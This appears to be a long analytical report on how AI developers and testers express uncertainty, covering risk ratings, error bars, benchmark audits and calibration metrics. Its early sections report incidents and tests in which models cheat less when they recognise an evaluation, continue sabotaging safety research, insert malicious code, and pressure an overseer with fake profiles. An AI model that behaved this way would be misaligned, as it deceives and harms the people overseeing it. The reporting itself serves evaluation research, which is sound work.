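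peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect in a small outside experiment. The task gave models an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line, which described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The line hinted at the purpose of the test as well as its existence, which may explain why it had an effect when OpenAI's plain announcement did not. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls the results very tentative. Because such measurements are expensive, the experiment covered only the change of wording that had seemed most telling in earlier tests. The design is simple, though, and a developer with a larger budget could run a test with and without such a line and report the difference with its own error bar.

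External testers also have difficulty knowing whether test results reflect behaviour in deployment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a version of Opus 5 before release. In one test, it gave the model transcripts in which an AI had already begun to sabotage safety research. Opus 5 continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples, and a 95% interval for that rate would run from about 0.02% to 0.5%. But when the institute showed Opus 5 pairs of real deployment data and synthetic copies, the model identified the real data 95% of the time. The institute wrote, in findings that Anthropic reproduced in the system card, that it could not be confident that good results represented behaviour in deployment.

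### Risk ratings and what changes them

Anthropic states its overall risk judgements in words. In February, it called the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April, it judged the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", and in June it used almost the same wording for Sonnet 5. In July, it again rated the risk "very low" for Opus 5. In August, the company raised its rating to "low". None of these ratings states a probability. Anthropic acknowledged at least one increase in risk while the rating was still "very low", and readers cannot tell how large that increase or the later change to "low" was.

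The wording matters more when a judgement depends on several steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires three failures, and a developer calls each one unlikely given the ones before it. The chance of all three is 0.1% if "unlikely" means 10%, and 2.7% if it means 30%. Two readers who interpret the word in these different ways could agree with every sentence of the argument and still differ by a factor of 27 in their estimates of the risk.

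Anthropic attributes the change from "very low" to "low" to greater uncertainty after its models attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests. A letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, describes one such incident, which the UK institute found. An agent running on Mythos 5 reportedly tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake profiles to pressure the person overseeing it. A follow-up letter quotes Anthropic's account of an incident in which Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.

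According to the follow-up letter, the earliest incident took place in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It published the Opus 5 card, with its "very low" rating, the next day. The evidence that later changed the rating already existed, but Anthropic had not yet found it. An error bar describes variation in the data an evaluator has collected, so it cannot account for records that nobody has read.

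The August Risk Report also revised Anthropic's February rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons because of a lapse in safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the lapse, which lasted eleven months and which Anthropic had not noticed when it made the February assessment. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the report, lists this rating as one of two that became more severe, though neither rose above "low". The February rating had assumed a safeguard that was partly missing, and testing the model would not have revealed that.

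Anthropic rated the risk from automated research and development, the danger that AI speeds up its own progress or other research too fast to control, as "low" and said separately that it was less confident than before. According to a news report carried by Webull, this was because the company's most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements in the models. Error bars are misleading here because they shrink as scores approach 100%, even though those scores reveal less about how capable the model is. On 500 questions, a score of 70% has an error bar of about 4 points either way, while a score of 98% has one of about 1.2 points. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, had already complained that with these tests saturated, Anthropic was "going on vibes".

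Anthropic changed its rating for alignment risk when it became more uncertain, but for automated research it reported greater uncertainty as lower confidence in a rating of "low". A standard form could have separate entries for how likely the harm is and how strong the evidence is for that estimate.

Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Opus 5 could significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. It treats the model as if it could and applies the corresponding protections, so a more precise estimate might not change that decision. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation, but the test was saturated and used simulated people, so Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive. This is more informative for readers than forcing the result into a pass or a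 fail.

Outsiders can also check a judgement expressed in words rather than as a probability, if the developer explains its reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to some unpublished material when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

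Mowshowitz had doubted the value of these documents, but wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong, because Anthropic was revealing new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. A rule requiring only a rating or only a probability would not have made Anthropic explain the eleven months without filters.

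## Audits of model reports across developers

A reader of a single system card cannot easily tell what its developer left out. STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers published in 2025, addresses this for benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. An auditor marks each of STREAM's 28 criteria as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer can do well with a badly designed test if the developer gives outsiders enough detail to see the flaws.

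*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports then available, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it was. All three auditors had helped to write STREAM.

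### What STREAM asks about uncertainty

Several of the criteria concern statistical error or the developer's doubts about its own conclusions.

| What the developer should report | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The number of questions in the test | Work out a rough error bar themselves |
| A measure of statistical uncertainty, and the number of runs | Judge whether a difference between two scores could be chance |
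| Who took the test as a human baseline, and how they scored | Tell whether the model's score is alarming |
| How far the graders agreed | See how much the score depends on who marked it |
| Which results would have changed the conclusion | Check the risk judgement against the evidence |
| Notable disagreements over what the results mean | See whether anyone contested the risk judgement |

No criterion covers the calibration of the model's answers. Calibration matters even in tests of a model's advice on weapons, because novices often cannot judge technical advice. If two models are right equally often, the one that flags its doubtful steps would help a novice more.

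### How the three reports scored

For most benchmarks, two of the three auditors scored the report independently, and all three then settled any disagreements. Only one auditor did the initial scoring for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The auditors also invited the companies' safety teams to object to their judgements.

Eight of the 23 criteria in the comparison were fully met by at least one developer, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No developer met the remaining seven. All three developers used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), in which a model must find the problem in a laboratory procedure, but they reported it differently.

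| Report | Labelled confidence intervals on VCT | Human baseline on VCT | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | No | Yes | 11 of 20 on one benchmark, 8 of 22 on another |
| Claude 4 | No | Yes | At most 11 of 23 on any benchmark |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | No | At most 5 of 19 on any benchmark |

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google gave labelled confidence intervals for VCT, but it met few of the other criteria. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human expert scores from other publications and found that the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of VCT. Readers needed this human baseline to see that the scores were worrying, because Google's intervals showed only how precise the scores were.

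OpenAI tested o3 and the older o1 on a version of VCT with one correct option per question, and both scored 59%. The test's developers recommend a harder version, in which the model must pick out every correct option, and they later measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1 on it. Error bars on OpenAI's result would not have revealed this gap between the models. The easier version may have reached its ceiling. OpenAI stated which version it used, but not how the choice might affect the result.

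None of the three companies gave an example question, a full account of how it had tried to get the model's best performance, or the concrete results that would have overturned its conclusions. The Claude 4 report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. If the answers were marked right or wrong, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way. Without an example question, outsiders also couldn't tell whether the test required planning or only recall.

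The missing conditions are relevant to the developer's uncertainty about risk. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, but not how several results would combine into a higher or lower rating. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial increase in risk. Developers could revise this set later.

### When a lead of three points is not a lead

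STREAM gives partial credit for any appropriate measure of statistical uncertainty and leaves the choice of measure to the evaluator. That choice can determine whether one model appears to outperform another.

Say one model gets 164 of 200 independent questions right, or 82%, and another gets 158 right, or 79%. Their error bars are about 5.3 and 5.6 points either way. If the models answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is

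$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{200} + \frac{0.79 \times 0.21}{200}} \approx 0.040.$$

The 95% interval for the difference is 3 points plus or minus 7.8, from a deficit of 4.8 points to a lead of 10.8. Two equally good models would differ by 3 points or more about 45% of the time by chance. Each model would have to answer about 1,340 questions for the 95% interval around a 3-point lead to just exclude zero.

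If both models answered the same 200 questions, the interval depends on how often they disagreed. If the first model alone was right on 16 questions and the second alone on 10, the interval runs from a deficit of 2 points to a lead of 8, which still includes zero. The lead would be hard to attribute to chance only if the models hardly ever disagreed. For example, if they disagreed on only six questions and the first model was right on all six, a split that lopsided would occur about 3% of the time between equally good models.

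These intervals would be too narrow if the questions were related, as they are on the reading test DROP. To correct for this, Miller adds a term to the simple formula:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i \neq j}(s_{i,c} - \bar{s})(s_{j,c} - \bar{s})}.$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score, 1 or 0, on question $i$ of cluster $c$ (for instance, the questions about one passage), $\bar{s}$ is the average score, and the inner sum covers all pairs of different questions in the same cluster. A pair adds to the sum if the model got both right or both wrong, and subtracts from it if the model got only one right. If the model tends to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the error bar widens.

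When every cluster has $m$ questions and the correlation between answers in a cluster is $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$. With 200 questions on 40 passages and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73. The error bar on the 82% score widens from 5.3 points to 9.2, and the error bar on the difference between separate tests widens from 7.8 to 13.4. At a correlation of 1, the 200 questions would provide no more information than 40 independent ones.

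Repeated runs of the same question also form a cluster. Ten runs of a 33-question test produce 330 replies, and a developer who treated them as independent would report an error bar of 5.4 points on a score of 50%. If the model gave the same answer to each question every time, the correct error bar would be 17 points, the same as for a single run.

SecureBio, the organisation behind VCT, reported a pre-release OpenAI model's score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, from at least ten runs. Even if the 0.3 is a single standard error, a test would need about 28,000 questions to produce it under the simple formula, far more than VCT contains. The figure most likely describes how much the score varied between runs on the same questions. That is useful, but someone who took it for the uncertainty about the model's skill in virology would be far too confident. A reporting rule would need to require developers to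 state which of the two an error bar measures.

Dependence between results also matters when combining evidence from many models. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) collected 71 quantitative results on AI progress and found that 52 came from a single programme, METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete. By a standard measure of concentration, the 71 results were equivalent to 1.85 equally represented sources. Shared tasks and methods can produce shared errors, so the 52 METR results are not 52 independent confirmations.

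### Meta, Google and open-weight developers

Meta voluntarily publishes a calibration figure for its own model and for competitors' models. The scorecard in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) lists "HLE Calibration" under miscalibration. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Muse Spark 1.1 had the lowest and therefore best score, 23.4, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 26.5, GPT-5.5 with 44.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 50.4. Its predecessor, Muse Spark 1.0, had scored 50.3. A company has an obvious reason to publish a comparison it wins, but Meta's scorecard also includes tests it loses, such as one for sycophancy.

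The scorecard doesn't give the formula behind these figures. If they are average gaps between confidence and accuracy in percentage points, a model could halve its figure without its confidence becoming a better guide to which answers are right. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and gets 40% right has a gap of 50 points. If its accuracy rises to 65%, the gap falls to 25 points, even though its confidence hasn't changed. Readers would need the accuracy beside the calibration figure to tell whether a model's answers or its confidence estimates had improved.

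Meta puts sample sizes and confidence intervals in an appendix. The scorecard has no intervals and prints the best result in bold, even when the gap is as small as GPT-5.5's 52.1 to Muse Spark 1.1's 52.0 on VCT. Meta also removes refusals and infrequent errors before scoring, so two models may be scored on slightly different sets of questions, which makes the sample sizes in the appendix more important. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, on the first model in the family, also has an appendix of confidence intervals, starting on page 155.

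Meta's wording about risk is easy to misread. The company could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1, without safeguards, met its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons and for cyberattacks. In the opening summary, Meta defines "reaching" the threshold to mean that it could not rule this out. A few pages later, it writes that the model reaches the threshold for chemical and biological weapons but that it cannot rule this out for cyberattacks. A reader who skipped the summary would think Meta was more certain about the first danger than the second. With safeguards, Meta rates the remaining risk as "moderate or lower", which covers at least two levels and doesn't indicate which one applies.

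*Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), Meta's September announcement of a newer model, includes a scorecard that covers agent tasks, coding, instruction-following and long documents, but not calibration. Announcements are naturally shorter than evaluation reports, so a rule requiring calibration figures would have to specify which document must include them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss of control, the danger that people could no longer restrain an AI system. Another section covers whether the model recognised weapons tests or deliberately underperformed on them. Both subjects concern the uncertainty in a risk judgement. The report also states in a heading that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. "Significant" could mean statistically detectable or large enough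 to matter, and a standard form could ask developers to use separate words for the two.

Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The newsletter Free Systems lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro among the 28 entries in *Model Cards*, its online index. With access to the weights, outsiders can read a model's token probabilities and draw the kind of reliability diagram that OpenAI published for GPT-4. They can also rerun a benchmark and calculate their own error bars. This weakens the case for requiring developers of open-weight models to publish these figures, but only if somebody else runs the tests. None of the 35 open-weight systems in Costa's sample had a task-length measurement from METR, although 26 of the 27 closed systems did. Outsiders also cannot reconstruct a developer's own judgement of the risk by testing the model.

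### Transparency scores, verifiability and length

Error bars are becoming more common, but broader audits are less encouraging. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average score of 40 out of 100 for openness about their models, down from 58 the year before. Scores varied widely, with IBM reaching 95. Companies usually disclosed the results of capability and risk tests, but they gave limited information on methods, and the results were hard to reproduce.

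Part of the fall in the average score may come from changes to the index. According to the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team made several of its 100 indicators stricter and scored four of the 13 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, for the first time, so the two averages are not fully comparable. The total score also combines evaluation with topics such as training data and computing power, so it cannot show on its own whether a company reports error bars or calibration.

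*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the research institute Simula, examines the card's verifiability and framing, and compares it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, because these depended on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. An error bar on such a result therefore describes a measurement that nobody else can repeat. Simula found similar practices at the other companies, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than they did about comparisons with competitors and about test material that had leaked into training data.

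Simula also objected to how Anthropic presented bad news. The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. Anthropic reported this in the card, but under what Simula calls a reassuring headline. A ratio like this should appear with the counts behind it. If the number of cases rose from 1 in 1,000 to 7 in 1,000, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 7% of the time, but it would almost never produce a rise from 10 to 70.

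Even complete reporting is of limited use if readers cannot find or compare the figures. For *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards totaling roughly 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words. Developers often ran different tests, and even on a shared benchmark they might use different versions, tools or amounts of reasoning. Clustered standard errors would not make those scores comparable, because they account for the choice of questions, not for differences in how developers ran the test.

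Campsie and colleagues tried to fit the most useful findings about each model onto a card the size of a trading card. On the GPT-6 Astra card, Free Systems shows only the number 99.9 for ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning.

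## Independent tests of model confidence and the problem of a standard metric

Developers choose their own tests, so readers can compare models only if someone puts the same questions to all of them. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, and Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, do this for dozens of models. Scale Labs asks models how confident they are, while Artificial Analysis counts how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining. Researchers at Stanford asked models for numerical ranges. A regulator looking for a standard calibration figure would probably start with tests like these.

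### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) introduced the set of hard academic questions (HLE) used for the calibration figures on Meta's scorecard. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions. The organisers considered a question only if several leading models failed it or, on multiple choice, did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this screen, and the final set has 2,500. As with SimpleQA, choosing questions that models get wrong can make models look more overconfident than they are in ordinary use.

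For the leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, each model gives a final answer and an estimate of its confidence, and another model, o3-mini, marks the answer. Scale Labs then computes a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. The calculation sorts answers into bins, as for the expected calibration error (ECE), but squares each gap before averaging:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}.$$

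RMS error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps get more weight than they do in ECE. If confidence is 60 points too high on half the answers and exactly right on the other half, the ECE is 30 points but the RMS error is 42. Scale Labs does not give the formula or the bins, and refers readers to the default settings of code from a 2022 paper.

When HLE launched in January 2025, models had calibration errors above 80 points and accuracies below 10%. By August 2025, the most accurate model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50 points. Calibration errors for all listed models ranged from 34 to 89 points. The table below gives results from the autumn 2026 leaderboard, with model names from the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column shows the calibration error that a model with the same accuracy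 would have if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| Second-highest accuracy | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |

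A model that is always certain has a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, so rising accuracy alone could explain much of the fall in calibration error since 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's calibration error is barely lower than it would be if the model were always certain. The model ranked just above it has almost the same accuracy but less than half the calibration error, a difference that an accuracy ranking would not show.

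Meta's scorecard listed 50.3 for Muse Spark 1.0 and 50.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scale Labs lists 50 and 51, which suggests Meta used the same formula.

Errors in the answer key also affect the measured calibration error. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in 2025 that about 30% of HLE's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and HLE's own team partly replicated this, according to an earlier copy of the encyclopedia article. If 10% of the answers in a key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly and with complete certainty would have a calibration error of about 10 percentage points. The Center for AI Safety, which created HLE with Scale AI, maintains a corrected version called HLE-Rolling and updated it in September 2026.

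Testers have not consistently kept reporting calibration error as they add models and new versions of the test. Sonnet 5.5, one of the leaderboard's newest entries, has an accuracy score and an error bar but no calibration error. Artificial Analysis scores HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, on accuracy alone, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

### AA-Omniscience and the willingness to guess

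Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, argue that benchmarks should measure calibration and abstention as well as correctness. Their test, whose net score Anthropic reports, also produces a "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines it as

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

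Because the denominator leaves out correct answers, the rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly among those it did not get right, not the share of its answers that are wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced the test in November 2025, reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. A year later, the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. The lowest rates on the current leaderboard are 4% for both Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, and 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model. In an earlier Artificial Analysis snapshot, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%.

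Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrong. Those wrong answers make up about 57% of the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly, and that share is its hallucination rate. Yet when Fable 5.2 does answer, it is right about 87% of the time. A tiny model that knew 5% of the answers and had a hallucination rate of 8% would get 7.6% of the questions wrong, so most of its answers would be false.

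Artificial Analysis accurately describes the rate as a model's tendency to guess when it does not know the answer, but the rate does not measure calibration. For example, a perfectly calibrated model might be 90% confident on 80 of 100 questions and 30% confident on the other 20. Its results would still depend on how confident it has to be before it answers.

| Answers only above | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Hallucination rate |
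|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78 | 22 | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | 72 | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

The model's knowledge and calibration are the same in every row. The only change is in how readily it answers, which a developer can alter with an instruction.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model learns something. If Fable 5.2 turned one abstention in every 100 questions into a correct answer, it would go from 12 wrong answers out of 21 questions not answered correctly to 12 out of 20, and its rate would rise from 57% to 60%. The firm's overall ranking gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The extra correct answer would therefore add 0.10 points for accuracy and subtract 0.14 for the higher rate, slightly lowering the model's overall score.

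In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Anthropic published Mythos 5.1's net score of 0.57 in September, before this change, so readers cannot compare it with Fable 5.2's 67.

### FermiEval and numerical ranges

Many useful answers are estimates. A model can give an estimate as a range and say how likely the range is to contain the true value, and a tester can check how often it does. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *LLMs are Overconfident*, using questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. One question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answer is a power of ten, in this case 10<sup>13</sup>.

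Epstein and colleagues asked several small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for ranges that should contain the answer 99% of the time, but the ranges contained it only about 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's ranges did not become more reliable when the researchers asked for more certainty. Ranges they built from this model's token probabilities did better.

| Intended coverage | Actual coverage, range stated by the model | Actual coverage, range from token probabilities |
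|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

With 500 test questions, each figure has an error bar of roughly 3 to 4 points. The differences within the middle column may therefore be due to chance, but the shortfalls are not. Epstein and colleagues tested models that were small and inexpensive at the time, and today's frontier models may do better.

Coverage alone is easy to satisfy with a range so wide that it is useless. Epstein and colleagues therefore used the Winkler score, which adds up the width of a range and a penalty for missing the answer:

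$$\text{score} = (U - L) + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times (\text{distance from the range to the answer}),$$

where $L$ and $U$ are the ends of the range, in powers of ten, and $\alpha$ is the permitted share of misses. Lower is better. For a 99% range $\alpha$ is 0.01, so missing by one power of ten costs 200 points.

All the answers lie between 10<sup>−100</sup> and 10<sup>100</sup>, so a program that always gave that whole range would never miss. It would score 200, and lower scores are better. GPT-4o-mini's 99% ranges scored about 238 and Claude 3.5 Haiku's about 322, so by this measure both models did worse than a range that contained no information.

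Epstein and colleagues corrected the ranges without changing the models. They measured how far the answers to 500 other questions fell outside each model's ranges, chose a margin large enough to cover the intended share of them, and added it to both ends of every new range. Coverage then came close to the intended level, and GPT-4o-mini's score at 99% fell to about 109. The method guarantees the intended coverage on average only if new questions resemble the ones used to set the margin. Because the margin is the same for every range, it also doesn't help identify which estimates are less reliable.

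### Three ways to obtain a confidence

A disclosure standard would have to specify where the confidence comes from.

| Method | What a tester needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Access to the probabilities of alternative tokens | Hard to apply to answers in free text |
| Stated confidence | Ordinary access to the model | Depends on how the tester asks |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Many runs of each question | A repeated mistake looks like certainty |

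Outsiders often cannot get token probabilities. Epstein and colleagues could use them only for GPT-4o-mini, because the other companies' interfaces did not provide enough of them. Reasoning models add another difficulty, because a model that settles on answer B while reasoning will probably give the letter B a probability near 100% in its final answer, even if the reasoning was shaky.

Anyone who can use a model can ask it to state its confidence. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) point out that the stated number is generated text and that its calibration depends on how one asks for it. The number is also usually round. If an event happens 0.2% of the time and a model can report probabilities only to two decimal places, it must report either 0, which rules the event out, or 0.01, which is five times too high. Rafe and Das show that such rounding sets a minimum calibration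 error for rare events.

Agreement among repeated answers can also be measured without special access, but asking every HLE question 100 times, as Wei and colleagues did with SimpleQA, would require 250,000 replies per model. The result also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how much a model varies its replies. Scale Labs runs models at a temperature of 0 where it can, which would make almost all the repeated answers agree. Artificial Analysis generally uses 0.6 for reasoning models.

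Methods of measuring a model's confidence can disagree widely. Two kinds of range from GPT-4o-mini, both intended to contain the true answer 99% of the time, differed in actual coverage by 26 percentage points on the same questions. Wei and colleagues had found a similar conflict between the confidence implied by o1-preview's repeated answers and the confidence it stated.

A model's answer can also depend on how a question is worded. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. A tester who repeats a question in one wording may therefore get the same answer every time and miss that the model would get it wrong in another wording.

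Rafe and Das tested models on coding facts from police reports of road crashes and checked the models' probabilities against 2,416 human judgements. Only one of the two frontier models they tested was calibrated as delivered. A third system, Jev, returns probabilities instead of text. Its developer, TypeSafe, says it trains Jev to match probabilities to outcomes, but had published no calibration metrics. Jev's probabilities ranked the reports well but were too high overall, and adjusting them with the human judgements reduced the calibration error by a factor of 3.3. TypeSafe sells these probabilities as its product and could have run such a check before release.

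Results also vary with the subject. Rafe and Das cite a 2026 study in which six frontier models coded attributes of fatal crashes in Arkansas. Performance differed more between attributes than between models. The study measured agreement with official records, not calibration, but it suggests that users may learn little about their own subject from an average over many.

Reasoning effort affects hallucination rates more in some models than in others. Fable 5.2's accuracy and net score imply about the same rate, roughly 57% to 59%, at each of its three highest settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort but must be at least 8% at its highest setting, which Artificial Analysis also tested and which is not among the three lowest rates. A published figure would have to name the setting, and ideally cover the one that most customers use.

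### Bins and small samples

Even if everyone obtained confidence in the same way, the ECE would still depend on the choice of bins. Suppose a model states 60% confidence on half its answers and 80% on the other half, but gets 80% of the first half right and only 60% of the second. The model is less accurate when it is more confident. With one bin from 50% to 100%, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the ECE is zero. With separate bins for the two halves, it is 0.20.

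Narrower bins avoid this cancellation but leave fewer answers in each. In a small bin, accuracy will differ from confidence by chance even if the model is perfectly calibrated. The ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so these chance gaps cannot cancel out, and the ECE is too high on average.

Say a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions, ten each at confidences of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. At 45% confidence it should get 4.5 out of ten right, which is impossible, so there is a gap whatever happens. For a bin of $n_k$ answers with confidence $p$, the average gap is roughly

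$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_k}}.$$

At 45% this is about 0.13, and at 5% about 0.06. Averaged over all ten bins, the expected ECE is about 0.10, although the true value is zero.

| Questions | Expected ECE of the perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

With 20 bins instead of ten, a perfectly calibrated model's expected calibration error (ECE) on 100 questions rises to about 0.14. A model that is overconfident by 5 percentage points on every answer would have an ECE of about 0.05 on 10,000 questions, so it would usually look better calibrated than the perfectly calibrated model tested on 100. If a rule let each developer choose the number of questions and bins, such misleading comparisons would be common.

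HLE is large enough that chance has little effect on the measured calibration error. With 100 answers in each bin, a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an RMS error of no more than about 5 points, far below most of the errors on the leaderboard.

A developer can use simulation to show how much of a model's expected calibration error (ECE) is due to chance. The developer draws random outcomes as if the model's stated probabilities were exactly right, computes the ECE, and repeats this a few thousand times. If the real ECE is no larger than most of the simulated ones, the test has not detected miscalibration. The simulation takes little computation because it needs no further answers from the model.

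### Scoring well without knowing more

Scale Labs writes that a well-calibrated model's average confidence should be similar to its accuracy, so a model that is 50% confident on average should be right about 50% of the time. Model B in the opening example met that description by giving the same confidence for every answer. If Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had stated 46% each time, its calibration error on HLE would have fallen from 51 to nearly zero.

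To do this, the developer needs to know roughly how accurate the model will be on the test. In 1998 the statisticians Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved, in *Asymptotic Calibration*, that a forecaster can pass a calibration test without any such knowledge. Their forecaster gives a chance of rain every day and then learns whether it rained. Any fixed rule can be made to fail, because an opponent who knew the rule could make it rain exactly when the forecast was below 50%. Foster and Vohra let the forecaster pick between forecasts at random, so the opponent cannot know the day's pick in advance. In the long run, such a forecaster can get arbitrarily close to perfect calibration, whatever the weather.

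A simpler proof that Foster published the following year shows how the trick works. The forecaster divides the possible forecasts into ten intervals, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and keeps a running count for each. If the forecaster has chosen 30–40% on 100 days and it rained on 44 of them, that interval has an excess of 4, because at most 40 rainy days would have been acceptable. If the forecaster has also chosen 40–50% on 100 days and it rained on 38 of them, that interval has a shortfall of 2, because at least 40 were needed.

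If any interval has neither an excess nor a shortfall, the forecaster chooses it. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring intervals with an excess in the lower and a shortfall in the upper, because the bottom interval can never have a shortfall and the top one can never have an excess. The forecaster picks one of them at random, with probabilities that balance the errors. Here it picks 30–40% with probability 1/3 and 40–50% with probability 2/3.

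If it rains, the excess of 4 grows by 0.6 or the shortfall of 2 shrinks by 0.6, depending on the pick. To see the effect on the sum of the squared errors, one multiplies each change by the size of the error and the chance of the pick:

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 4 \times 0.6 \;-\; \tfrac{2}{3} \times 2 \times 0.6 = 0.$$

If it stays dry, the changes are 0.4 in the opposite directions and cancel in the same way. Only the square of the day's own change remains, and it is at most 1, so the expected sum of squared errors after $T$ days is at most $T$. With ten intervals, the errors themselves add up to at most about $\sqrt{10T}$. After 100,000 days, that bound is 1,000, or an average of one percentage point per forecast, and the average keeps shrinking even though the forecaster never looks at the sky.

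A model could not use this method during an ordinary exam, because it does not learn after each question whether it was right. A company could use it if it continually receives graded answers from customers. In either case, the theorem implies that good calibration alone is not evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the subject.

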